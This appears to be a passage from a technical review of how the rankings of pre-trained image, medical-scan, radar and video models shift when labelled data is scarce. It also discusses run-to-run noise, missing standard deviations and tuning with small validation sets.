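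| 1% | EVA, transformer | 41.10, 46.65, 46.65 | 2.62 | 3.20 |

They concluded that the errors are generally small and that single runs can be trusted. This is reasonable with 100% of the labels, but not with 1%, where EVA's three runs differ by 5.6 points. The main results table uses the lowest of the three.

The repeated runs may also understate the noise. Two of EVA's scores agree to a hundredth of a point, as do two of MILAN's, and independent runs would rarely come so close. Zhuang and colleagues measured an SD of 0.10 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, ten times MILAN's figure. The EVA and MILAN runs may have shared more randomness than intended. Marks and colleagues note that they did not cover the uncertainty from pre-training.

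If every network had an SD of 3.2 points at 1% of the labels, two single runs would need to differ by about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The eight best ResNets at 1% are within 6.1 points of each other, so their order is unresolved. PixMIM's deficit of 25.4 points under the standard recipe is far larger than 9 points.

More repeats would have taken little compute. The paper estimates that fine-tuning on 1% of the labels takes 1.0 processor-hours for a ResNet-50 and 1.5 for a transformer. Ten more runs of all 26 networks would take about 305 processor-hours, less than two full fine-tunings of a single transformer at 184 hours each.

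Small gaps between methods are common when all the labels are available. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) notes that most recent self-supervised methods improve on their predecessor by only about one point, and asks whether such gains are due to chance. In the 26-network comparison, six ResNets score between 75.6% and 76.5% with all the labels. With 1% of the labels, their scores span 6.1 points and their order changes.

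### Larger networks gain most at 1%

Chen and colleagues pre-trained 13 ResNets of different depth and width with the same self-supervised method, SimCLRv2. The smallest had 24 million weights and the largest 795 million. After fine-tuning, the accuracy gap between these two grew as labels became scarcer.

| Network | 100% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 83.1 | 80.1 | 74.9 |
| Smallest | 76.3 | 68.4 | 57.9 |
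| Gap (points) | 6.8 | 11.7 | 17.0 |

When Chen and colleagues trained the same networks from scratch on all the labels, the gap was only 3.9 points. The wide gap at 1% agrees with Hoiem and colleagues' finding that larger fine-tuned networks did not do badly with little data.

The order of the networks barely changed between 100% and 1% of the labels. Three of the 78 pairs swapped places, and one more pair tied at 100%. In each pair that swapped, the lead at 100% was at most 0.6 points. Each accuracy is a single score, so these swaps may be chance. The result fits the conjecture that sufficiently large networks keep their order, although that conjecture is about training on the labelled examples alone.

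### Pre-training against training from scratch

Pre-training has a large lead over random initial weights when labels are few, and much of the debate is about what happens to this lead when labels are plentiful. The two studies that framed this debate both tested object detection (finding and naming the objects in a photograph) on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found that detectors trained from random weights matched those pre-trained on ImageNet if they trained for long enough, even with 10% of the COCO images. With about 1%, the pre-trained detectors were well ahead. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) found that ImageNet pre-training helped with a fifth of COCO's labels but hurt with all of them. Self-training, in which a trained model labels more images for a second model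 to learn from, helped at every dataset size.

Chen and colleagues' results on ImageNet agree for small networks. With 1% of the labels, their pre-trained ResNet-50 was 45.6 percentage points ahead of the one they trained from scratch and 32.5 ahead of the stronger baseline they quote. With all the labels, the pre-trained network scored 76.3% and the network trained from scratch 76.6%. This 0.3-point difference between single runs is effectively a tie, and the two methods had unequal computing time, since pre-training lasted 800 epochs and supervised training 90.

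Pre-training kept its lead for larger networks. Using all the labels, the largest one scored 83.1% with pre-training and 80.5% without. The lead therefore disappeared only for particular networks and training lengths. In the CIFAR-100 curves that Hoiem and colleagues fitted, fine-tuning from ImageNet was also still 9 points ahead of training from scratch at 400 images per class.

### Medical scans

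In *VoxForge*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2026) tested frozen networks on three-dimensional medical scans. They pre-trained VoxForge, a vision transformer, on 235,000 MRI and CT volumes by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. The main competing model, nnF-ViT, is a transformer from the nnFoundation project, pre-trained on 2.1 million volumes by reconstructing hidden regions.

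Anirudh and Thiagarajan kept each network frozen and trained a decoder on top to outline organs, vessels or lesions. They retrained the decoders on shrinking, nested subsets of the training scans, using the same subsets for every network. The score is Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 100. They averaged scores over three decoder seeds for each fold and report the SD over three folds.

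| Task | Networks compared | Gap, all labels | Gap, 25% | Gap, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart chambers (MRI) | VoxForge minus nnF-ViT | 2.7 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| Hippocampus (MRI) | VoxForge minus nnF-ViT | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Brain arteries (CT) | VoxForge minus nnF-ViT | 14.3 | 19.0 | 28.1 |
| Stroke lesions (CT) | VoxForge minus nnF-ViT | 25.8 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Stroke lesions (CT) | VoxForge minus SPECTRE | 2.2 | −0.3 | −4.2 |

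On the first three tasks, the lead widens steadily as the number of labels falls. For the heart, the 5% subset contains eight scans, and the SDs across folds are 4.7 points for VoxForge and 6.4 for nnF-ViT. If the folds were independent, the widening of 13.1 points would be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is at the edge of significance with so few folds. The evidence for the lead itself is stronger, since VoxForge was significantly ahead on paired intervals for all three heart structures at every label fraction.

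The gap between two methods can also narrow as labels become scarce. On the stroke data, VoxForge scores 42.7 and nnF-ViT 16.9 with all 272 training scans, but 10.3 and 5.2 with 14 scans. At that point both networks perform so poorly that there is little room for a difference. Bornschein and colleagues expected the gap between any two networks to narrow in this way when there are almost no training examples.

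SPECTRE, a transformer pre-trained on CT scans alone, appears to overtake VoxForge on stroke lesions when labels are scarce, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. If the folds are treated as independent, SPECTRE leads by 1.7 standard errors with 5% of the labels, and VoxForge leads by 1.0 with all of them. With three folds, neither lead is significant. Both methods used the same folds, so comparing them fold by fold would give a sharper test.

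A separate comparison on TotalSegmentator, a dataset of CT scans with outlined organs, covers seven networks at 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels (3, 29 and 293 scans). VoxForge ranks first each time, and its lead over nnF-ViT grows from 2.0 points to 3.9 and then 5.9. The ranking at 1% is the same as at 100%, except that the two nnFoundation networks, which were 0.1 points apart with all the labels, swap places.

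The developers ran these tests on their own network, though the shared decoders, scans and seeds remove some of the usual unfairness. Each network was pre-trained only once, so the SDs leave out any variation between pre-training runs.

### Radar images

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) contains the clearest example of a change in ranking measured with repeated labelled subsets. SAR, or synthetic aperture radar, produces images that look very different from photographs. The task was to recognise 40 classes of vehicle. For each of six subset sizes, Inkawhich drew ten random labelled subsets and used the same ones for every network.

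The networks included DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained on ordinary pictures from the web, and a copy that Inkawhich had pre-trained further on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other datasets. Both were then fine-tuned on the task with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Labelled images per class | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All |
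|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-pre-trained DINOv2 | 22.1 | 34.2 | 45.5 | 60.5 | 79.6 | 90.1 | 98.6 |
| Original DINOv2 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 61.5 | 82.7 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Gap (points) | +7.3 | +8.9 | +5.8 | −1.0 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −0.2 |

The full training set has about 1,700 images per class, so second place changes hands between roughly 3% and 6% of the labels. Another copy of DINOv2, whose extra pre-training included this dataset's unlabelled training images, came first at every subset size.

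Inkawhich reports averages without SDs, although ten runs per cell would have been enough to estimate them well. With ten shared subsets, a paired test would find the 3.1-point gap at 250 images per class significant if the differences between the two networks had an SD below 4.3 points. The SD is almost certainly lower than that with 10,000 training images in total. The 7.3-point gap at 10 images per class would be significant with an SD of up to 10 points. The ranking of these two trained models therefore probably does reverse, but the one-point gap at 100 images per class is too small to show exactly where.

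The reversal also depends on how the network is adapted. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, or a small classifier trained on frozen features, the radar-pre-trained copy was ahead at every subset size, including the full set. The original network overtook it only with fine-tuning, which also adjusts the features.

In the same paper, Inkawhich compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on ten radar tasks, using all the labels, but the gaps are often too small to interpret. On average, LoRA was 1.2 points ahead for the original DINOv2 and 0.9 points behind for the copy pre-trained on radar data, and the paper gives no SDs for these averages. Two of its tables list LoRA results for what seems to be the same experiment on the 40-class task with all the labels, and they differ by up to 0.4 points, twice the final gap in the table above.

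### Order kept, gap widened, reversal or near-tie

The table sorts the main comparisons by what happened as labels became scarce. A positive gap means the network named first was ahead, and the numbers are in points of accuracy or Dice.

| Outcome | Comparison | Gap with many labels | Gap with few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order kept | BEiT v2 against DINO, both transformers | +3.5 (100%) | +2.6 (1%) |
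| Gap widened | Largest against smallest SimCLRv2 network | +6.8 (100%) | +17.0 (1%) |
| Gap widened | VoxForge against nnF-ViT, heart | +2.7 (100%) | +15.8 (5%) |
| Tie became a wide gap | ResNet-50, pre-trained against from scratch | −0.3 (100%) | +45.6 (1%) |
| Reversal | PixMIM transformer against MoCo v3 ResNet-50 | +3.0 (100%) | −25.4 (1%) |
| Reversal | Original against radar-pre-trained DINOv2 | +3.1 (250 per class) | −7.3 (10 per class) |
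| Near-tie | DINO against BYOL, both ResNet-50 | +0.4 (100%) | −4.8 (1%) |
| Near-tie | VoxForge against SPECTRE, stroke | +2.2 (100%) | −4.2 (5%) |

Networks that share a pre-training method and differ only in size tend to keep their ranking as labels become scarcer, but the gaps between them widen. The gap between pre-trained networks and those trained from scratch widens most, and can grow from nothing to more than 30 points.

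Rankings tend to reverse between networks that depend on fine-tuning to different degrees. PixMIM and the original DINOv2 both start with features poorly suited to the task, and both overtake a rival once there are enough labels to reshape those features. Their error levels off at a lower value than the rival's, but they need more labels to approach it.

Near-ties occur mostly between methods of the same family, such as two ways of matching views with a ResNet-50. With all the labels, these methods differ by a few tenths of a point, and with 1% of the labels, their order can depend on a single normalisation layer.

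## Video benchmarks with few labelled clips

Rankings of video methods also change when labels are scarce, and it is harder than with images to tell how much of the change is due to chance. Clips take longer to label than pictures, and some labels need an expert. *SeFAR* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses gymnastics clips with labels such as "pike sole circle backward with 0.5 turn to handstand". Training on clips also takes more computation. Sixteen frames have 16 times as many pixels as one picture, and the computation in a transformer that compares every patch with every other grows with the square of the number of patches. Researchers therefore run fewer experiments and seldom repeat the pre-training.

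Test sets are small too. UCF-101, a set of YouTube clips showing 101 actions, has 3,783 test clips. At 65% accuracy, a test set this size adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, more than three times the noise from ImageNet's validation set.

Another problem is that the usual benchmarks resemble the pre-training data. For years, the standard test of a self-supervised video method was to pre-train on Kinetics-400 without its labels and fine-tune on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. All three datasets consist largely of online clips in which one camera films one well-framed person, and they share many actions. A high score may therefore show only that the method does well on clips like those it was pre-trained on.

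### Nine convolutional networks on 1,000 clips

Thoker, Doughty and colleagues (2022), in *How Severe is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?*, tested whether the usual rankings hold on other data and with fewer labels. They took nine R(2+1)D-18 networks, which are 18-layer convolutional networks that filter space and time separately, that other groups had pre-trained on Kinetics-400 without labels. For comparison, they added one network pre-trained with the Kinetics labels and one with random initial weights. They fine-tuned each network on 1,000 clips, spread evenly over the classes, and then repeatedly doubled the number of clips up to the full training set.

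| Dataset | Content | Training clips | Share in 1,000 clips | Clips per class in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Varied actions from YouTube | 9,537 | 10.5% | 10 |
| NTU-60 | Daily actions filmed in a laboratory | 40,320 | 2.5% | 17 |
| Gym-99 | Gymnastics competitions | 20,484 | 4.9% | 10 |
| Something-Something v2 | People handling objects | 168,913 | 0.6% | 6 |

The networks were fine-tuned for the same number of epochs at every training-set size, so one fine-tuned on 1,000 UCF-101 clips received about a tenth as many weight updates as one fine-tuned on the full set.

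The paper also gives SDs over three seeds for the full sets and the 1,000-clip subsets of UCF-101 and Gym-99. The table shows the mean accuracy and SD for some of the networks.

| Pre-training | UCF-101, all | UCF-101, 1,000 | Gym-99, all | Gym-99, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 92.1 ± 0.1 | 51.3 ± 0.1 |
| GDT | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 78.4 ± 0.2 | 90.5 ± 0.1 | 45.6 ± 0.6 |
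| TCLR | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 72.6 ± 1.9 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 26.3 ± 1.0 |
| CtP | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 61.0 ± 1.5 | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 1.9 |
| RSPNet | 88.7 ± 0.1 | 74.7 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 0.0 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| None | 77.3 ± 0.9 | 38.3 ± 1.4 | 89.8 ± 0.1 | 22.7 ± 3.5 |

When the labels are cut to 1,000 clips, the average SD over all eleven networks rises from 0.35 to 1.2 points on UCF-101 and from 0.14 to 1.25 points on Gym-99. Across the ten pre-trained networks, the Spearman correlation between the rankings on the full set and on 1,000 clips is 0.70 for UCF-101 and 0.40 for Gym-99.

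The clearest reversal is between two trained networks, CtP, which learns by predicting the path of an image patch that moves through a clip, and RSPNet, which learns partly by comparing playback speeds. On UCF-101, CtP was 1.4 points ahead with all the clips and 13.7 points behind with 1,000. Both gaps are many times larger than their standard errors. Thoker and colleagues fine-tuned every network on the same random subset, so the SDs don't include the variance between subsets, but choosing a different ten clips for each of the 101 classes is unlikely to close a 13.7-point gap.

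The evidence about the two methods is weaker, because each network comes from a single pre-training run. A second run could easily shift a score by more than 1.4 points, as it did for I-JEPA, so CtP and RSPNet might tie on the full set. RSPNet would very probably still lead with 1,000 clips.

CtP's features probably explain its poor results with few labels. A linear classifier on CtP's frozen features reaches 37.9% on UCF-101, compared with 76.6% for RSPNet. Thoker and colleagues also found that the features of GDT, TCLR and RSPNet resemble those from supervised pre-training, while CtP's do not. CtP needs many labelled clips to reshape its features, just as PixMIM and the original DINOv2 needed many labelled images. When Thoker and colleagues trained only a linear classifier at each subset size, the networks' ranking changed much less.

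Supervised pre-training beat every self-supervised method on UCF-101 and Gym-99, and its lead grew as labels became scarce. On Gym-99 it led the best self-supervised network by 0.1 points with all the clips and by 5.7 with 1,000. On NTU-60, however, four self-supervised methods beat supervised pre-training at 1,000 to 4,000 clips. Supervised pre-training also has the advantage of having learned from the labels of the whole Kinetics training set, which the clip counts don't include.

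### Twenty-two methods in SEVERE++

*SEVERE++* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 22 methods. Ten are convolutional and use the same R(2+1)D-18 network. The other twelve are transformers that use the ViT-B architecture. Seven of these are "video-only" and learn from Kinetics-400 by filling in hidden parts of clips, while five are "video-text" and learn to match pictures or clips with captions. The datasets and subset sizes are the same as in 2022.

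The 2025 paper reports no repeated runs or SDs, so the three-seed results from 2022 are the best available estimate of run-to-run variation. With those SDs, the 2.8-SD threshold for a gap between two single runs on UCF-101 is about 1 point with all the clips and 3.3 points with 1,000. These SDs come from convolutional networks, and transformers may vary more or less between runs.

The ten pre-trained networks that appear in both papers have the same accuracies on the full Gym-99 set, but their scores with 1,000 UCF-101 clips differ by up to 2.7 points between the papers. CtP was 3.6 points behind another method, Pretext-Contrast, in the 2022 paper and is 1.0 point ahead in SEVERE++. On Gym-99 with 1,000 clips, nine of the ten scores are lower in the later paper and none is higher. This consistent drop suggests a shared cause, such as a new draw of clips.

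The table gives the accuracies of the transformers, except for one video-only method, MGM, which has no published figure for 1,000 clips.

| Network | UCF-101, all | UCF-101, 1,000 | Gym-99, all | Gym-99, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Video-only** | | | | |
| MME | 95.8 | 79.2 | 90.7 | 32.8 |
| SIGMA | 95.4 | 82.9 | 89.7 | 27.2 |
| MGMAE | 95.2 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 24.1 |
| VideoMAE | 94.2 | 74.6 | 86.8 | 25.9 |
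| MVD | 94.0 | 67.1 | 82.5 | 20.1 |
| Supervised on Kinetics | 93.6 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 23.8 |
| EVEREST | 93.3 | 56.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
| **Video-text** | | | | |
| UMT | 96.0 | 78.4 | 89.9 | 26.5 |
| ViCLIP | 95.2 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 22.1 |
| VindLU | 94.5 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 25.6 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 21.8 |
| LocoMotion | 92.0 | 79.5 | 89.5 | 23.6 |

Thoker and colleagues describe supervised pre-training as the worst of the video-only group with full data. This holds on three of the datasets, but on UCF-101 EVEREST scores 0.3 points lower. With 1,000 clips, supervised pre-training is among the best on UCF-101 and NTU-60, which Thoker and colleagues attribute to the actions both datasets share with Kinetics-400. On Gym-99, which has little overlap with Kinetics, supervised pre-training stays near the bottom.

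On UCF-101, the supervised network overtakes four self-supervised ones when the labels are cut to 1,000 clips. On the full set it was within a point of VideoMAE and MVD, so it may have been tied with them. It overtakes MME by 2.6 points, less than the 3.3 needed. Only the change against MGMAE, from 1.6 points behind to 4.6 ahead, passes both thresholds. NTU-60 gives better evidence of a change in rank. On the full set there, the supervised network is 2.8 to 6.8 points behind every other video-only transformer, so its high rank with 1,000 clips is a real change and not the reshuffling of a near-tie.

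UMT, a video-text method, scores highest in its group on the full UCF-101 and lowest with 1,000 clips. ViCLIP and LocoMotion are only about a point ahead of it there, so its last place means little. But UMT leads VindLU by 1.5 points and CLIP by 2.4 on the full dataset, and trails them by 5.6 and 4.1 with 1,000 clips. If the SDs of transformers are like those of the convolutional networks, both reversals are large enough to trust without repeated runs.

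In the video-text group, the best method with all the clips is generally also the best with fewer on every dataset except UCF-101, and it is usually UMT. The lower rankings change more. On Gym-99, ViCLIP falls from second to fourth, although the second, third and fourth networks were within 0.4 points of one another on the full set. Thoker and colleagues suggest that the group is more stable because it was pre-trained on much more data, 2.5 million to 400 million captioned pictures or clips compared with 240,000 Kinetics clips. But the five methods did not use the same data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of its data.

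### Convolutional networks against video transformers

On Kinetics-400, the best self-supervised transformer reaches 81.3% and the best convolutional network 68.1%. With 1,000 clips from other datasets, the order can reverse. The best convolutional method beats the best video-only transformer 66.1% to 49.4% on NTU-60 and 44.6% to 32.8% on Gym-99. These leads of 16.7 and 11.8 points are too large to be noise.

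The convolutional networks were ahead of the transformers even on the full sets, by 0.3 points on NTU-60 and 2.1 on Gym-99, and the gap widened as labels became scarcer. Having fewer labels therefore did not reverse the ranking on either dataset. On UCF-101 the transformers led by 4.7 points with all the clips and by about 5 with 1,000. In these comparisons, the ranking depends more on the choice of dataset than on the number of labels.

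The convolutional networks also depend less on pre-training. Without it, they reach 92.9% on the full NTU-60 set, and the best pre-training adds only 1.4 points. A ViT-B without pre-training reaches 60.6%. This fits the earlier finding that built-in assumptions about images can replace labels, but the networks differed in more than architecture. The convolutional networks took 32 small frames per clip and the transformers 16 larger ones, and their augmentation and pre-training methods also differed.

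On ImageNet, a linear probe with all the labels predicted the ranking with 1% of the labels better than full fine-tuning did. The video results are mixed. For the seven video-only networks in the table, the ranking with 1,000 UCF-101 clips correlates at 0.82 with the linear-probe ranking and 0.57 with the fine-tuning ranking. For the ten pre-trained convolutional networks of 2022, the correlations are 0.60 and 0.70. With so few networks, neither difference is reliable.

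### Semi-supervised action recognition at 1%, 5% and 10%

Research papers compare semi-supervised methods at fixed label fractions, and the order often differs between fractions.

In *Heterogeneous Skeleton-Based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) recognise actions from body-joint positions rather than directly from video frames. They pre-train one network on two types of skeleton, one with 25 joints from a depth sensor and one with 17 joints estimated from ordinary video. They then fine-tune it on 1% or 5% of the NTU-60 labels, about 7 or 34 clips per class. The cross-subject test uses people who do not appear in the training set, and the cross-view test uses a different camera position.

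| Method | Cross-subject, 1% | Cross-subject, 5% | Cross-view, 1% | Cross-view, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 55.0 | 76.3 | 55.0 | 79.1 |
| UmURL | 59.6 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 78.6 |
| 3s-CMD | 55.6 | 74.3 | 55.5 | 77.2 |

The new method leads with 5% of the labels but comes fourth with 1%, behind the two other methods in the table and CPM, which the table omits. Wang and colleagues call the difference a surprise and explain that a shared representation of two skeleton types is harder to learn and needs more data. They drew the labelled clips at random and give no SDs. UmURL's lead of 4.6 points at 1% would be significant if the single-run SD were below 1.6 points, which is plausible. For the new method's lead at 5% to be significant, the SD would have to be below 0.6 points in the cross-subject test and below 0.2 in the cross-view test. The results are good evidence that the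 new method loses more accuracy than UmURL when labels are cut, but weak evidence that it is better at 5%.

Huang and colleagues tested semi-supervised methods on gymnastics and diving videos. Their method, SeFAR, scores highest on Gym-99, with 39.0% at 5% of the labels and 56.9% at 10%. The order of the methods it beats depends on how many labels are used. LTG, which uses the changes between frames as an extra input, leads the transformer SVFormer 34.3% to 31.4% at 5% but trails it 45.8% to 47.9% at 10%.

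Five per cent of Gym-99 is 1,024 clips, about as many as in the SEVERE subsets, where the average SD was 1.25 points. With that SD, two single runs would have to differ by about 3.5 points before the difference was unlikely to be chance. Neither of these gaps is that large, so the reversal may be chance. On diving, LTG is 0.7 points ahead at 5% and 6.5 behind at 10%, which looks more like a tie followed by a clear gap. MemDPC, an older method in the table, also shows a sign of noise, scoring 20.7% on uneven-bars exercises with 10% of the labels but 19.1% with 20%.

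*Semi-Supervised Audio-Visual Video Action Recognition with Audio Source Localization Guided Mixup* (Kang and Kim, 2025) reports results on Kinetics-400 with one and five labelled clips per class instead of the usual six. Its method adds sound to SVFormer and uses the likely source of the sound to decide which parts of two clips to mix. It scores 19.1% with one clip per class and 48.6% with five, compared with 16.7% and 47.6% for the better version of SVFormer.

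The two versions of SVFormer differ only in whether the confidence threshold for using a prediction as a label is fixed or adjusted for each class. On UCF-51, the 51 classes of UCF-101 that come with sound, the adjustable threshold is 2.8 points ahead with one labelled clip per class and 1.1 behind with five. The pattern is the same on VGGSound, a set of clips chosen for their sounds, but the gaps are smaller. On Kinetics-400, the adjustable threshold is 0.7 points ahead in both settings. UCF-51 has about 1,400 test clips, so 1.1 points is about 15 clips. Kang and Kim report one result per setting, and with one labelled clip per class, the choice of clips could move the scores by several points.

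In Kang and Kim's table, two semi-supervised convolutional methods, TCL and LTG, score only 2.3% and 3.4% on Kinetics-400 with five clips per class. Earlier papers reported 4.4% and 5.2% for training from scratch on six clips per class. TCL and LTG probably did not train properly, so the transformers' lead over them may be exaggerated.

*LEViL* (2026) reports the largest lead at 1%. It trains a small convolutional network, a 3D ResNet-18, with help from a frozen model trained to match videos with text. One model captions the unlabelled clips, and software turns the captions into a vocabulary of 2,391 terms. The frozen model scores how well each term fits each clip, and the small network learns to reproduce the scores. During fine-tuning, the frozen model also scores the unlabelled clips against the target dataset's action names. The table gives UCF-101 accuracy for the methods with results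 at both fractions.

| Method | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| LEViL | 54.3 | 73.3 |
| TimeBalance | 29.1 | 69.8 |
| FD-VLM | 24.2 | 62.4 |
| Cross-Model Pseudo-Labeling | 23.8 | 67.6 |
| Supervised, from scratch | 8.2 | 24.0 |

LEViL's lead shrinks from 25.2 points at 1% to 3.5 at 10%. The frozen model has the class names and was trained on a great deal of video, so it supplies information that the other methods can get only from labels, which matters most when labels are scarce. The table has no row for the frozen model alone, so it is unclear how much of the 54.3% comes from that model and how much from LEViL's training procedure. Cross-Model Pseudo-Labeling and FD-VLM swap places, but their 0.4-point gap at 1% amounts to 15 test clips, so they are effectively tied there.

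### Splits, backbones and missing SDs

These four papers differ in how they choose the labelled clips and in which networks they compare.

| Paper | Labelled clips | Networks in the comparison | SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Random 1% and 5% | Skeleton networks with different inputs | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 5%, 10% and 20% | ResNet-18 from scratch; vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet | None |
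| Kang and Kim | One or five per class | ResNet-18s; ViT-B | None |
| *LEViL* | 1% and 10%, on the splits used for SeFAR | Mostly 3D ResNet-18, some with pre-trained teachers | None |

Even the label fraction can be ambiguous. One per cent of UCF-101 is 95 clips, fewer than its 101 classes, so a "1%" split either leaves out some classes or contains slightly more than 1% of the clips. LEViL's table also includes some scores from earlier papers, including one from another group's reimplementation of the method. Those scores may come from different labelled clips, so the comparison is not paired, and every difference in score includes the full variance from the choice of labelled clips.

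Differences in pre-training are probably a larger problem. In Huang and colleagues' table, SVFormer has 121 million weights and starts from ImageNet pre-training, while LTG has 68 million and starts from random weights. A gap in their results could come from the semi-supervised method, the architecture or the pre-training. LEViL's table leaves out transformers to make the comparison fairer, but LEViL's own network learns from a much larger pre-trained model.

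The semi-supervised tables also omit a strong competitor, which is fine-tuning a pre-trained network on the labelled clips alone. Ten per cent of UCF-101 is about 950 clips, close to the 1,000 in SEVERE. Fine-tuned on those 1,000 clips, the R(2+1)D-18 reached 86.6% after supervised pre-training on Kinetics and 78.4% after GDT's self-supervised pre-training. Both results are above LEViL's 73.3%, although the network is similar in depth and the fine-tuning did not use UCF-101's unlabelled clips. UCF-101 resembles Kinetics, which favours this approach. But on Gym-99, which does not resemble Kinetics, GDT reached 45.6% with 1,000 clips, while the larger version of SeFAR reached 39.0% with 1,024. The papers used different labelled clips and training recipes, so confirming the order would require running both approaches on the same splits.

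## Tuning and model selection when labels are few

Comparing two methods on the same labelled examples can still be unfair if researchers tuned one more carefully. They choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size, by trying several combinations and keeping the best. With few labels, this choice can change accuracy by ten points or more, which is enough to create or erase a difference in rank between methods.

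### From search space to final run

Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, compared methods that learn from a small labelled set alone, without pre-training on other data. Their search had four steps:

1. Define the search space. They allowed learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, three batch sizes and a wide range of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
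2. Set the number of trials. They tried 250 combinations on the two datasets with the smallest images and 100 on the other three, stopping weak trials early.
3. Score each trial on a labelled validation set. They held out about 40% of the labelled images, or 200 images on a dataset of 500.
4. Run the winner. They retrained with the chosen settings on all the labelled images, using ten seeds, and only then measured accuracy on the test set.

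They ran three searches per dataset, using a different labelled subset for each search where the dataset was large enough. This gave 30 final runs per method.

Tuning and model selection can each favour one method over another. The usual defaults for large datasets are a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. On the small datasets, the best learning rates for an ordinary classifier were 100 to 1,000 times lower, and the best weight decay was up to 100 times higher. A search close to the defaults would have missed these values.

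### Validation sets that are too large or too small

Researchers who hide most of the training labels often keep the whole validation set. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that many papers on SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits, trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on about 7,000 more. Anyone who had 8,000 labels would train on most of them. A large validation set also helps methods with many sensitive settings, because it makes good settings unrealistically easy to find.

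Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, found that tuning on far more labelled images than the training set contains was still widespread. In one benchmark, models were trained on 80 or 400 labelled images of kidney cells and tuned on 23,640. MULAN's ImageNet results have the same flaw, because the hyperparameter search used all 50,000 validation images, about four times as many as the 1% labelled training subset contains.

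A realistic validation set is small, so its scores are noisy. The binomial formula for test-set noise also applies to validation images and gives these standard errors in percentage points.

| True accuracy | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

On 100 images, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%. Comparing two settings on the same images removes part of this noise. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.2/100), or 4.5 points, compared with 5.7 points for separate sets of 100 images.

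Oliver and colleagues estimated that nearly 20,000 validation images are needed to be 95% confident of measuring an error rate to within one point. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which is cautious because it holds for any error rate. The binomial formula gives about 4,300 images at 87% accuracy, still more than the 4,000 training labels in the usual CIFAR-10 experiment. They also scored trained models on ten separate validation sets of each size. Some methods could be told apart with 1,000 SVHN images, as many as in the training set, but not with 100, even when the comparison used the differences between methods on the same images.

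Researchers can still find good settings with a small validation set, because accuracy often varies far more between settings than between methods. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings whose true accuracies have an SD of 5 points, and any two of the resulting models disagree on 20% of images, as above. The table shows how much higher the chosen setting's expected true accuracy is than the average setting's, assuming normal distributions.

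| SD of true accuracies | 100 validation images | 1,000 images | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

With 100 images, the search finds most of the available gain when settings differ widely, but only a third when they are close. Huang and colleagues' results fit the first case. They used validation sets of 235 to 600 images, never larger than the training set, and the test accuracy of all 16 methods rose fairly steadily during the search.

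Rare classes make a validation set less informative than its size suggests. Huang and colleagues use AIROGS, a dataset of eye photographs that doctors graded for glaucoma. Its validation set has 600 images, but only 60 show the disease. They score balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so those 60 images count for half the result. At 70% accuracy on both classes, the standard error is about 3 points, compared with 1.9 for ordinary accuracy.

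### The best of ten equal runs

If ten settings are equally good, their scores differ only by chance. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean. The table applies this to FixMatch's SDs on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 and with 40 labels.

| Runs tried | Expected best, in SDs above the mean | Gain at 4,000 labels (SD 0.15) | Gain at 40 labels (SD 3.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
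| 2 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.4 | 8.4 |

Selecting a result that scored well by chance adds a few tenths of a point when labels are plentiful, but with four labels per class it can add more than the gains reported for most new methods.

Picking the winner inflates its published score only if the researcher picks by test accuracy. If the researcher picks on validation images, the winner's validation score is inflated but its test score is unbiased. MULAN's scores were inflated by picking on test accuracy, but by less than 1.54 SDs of the observed scores, because some of the difference between its ten results must be real.

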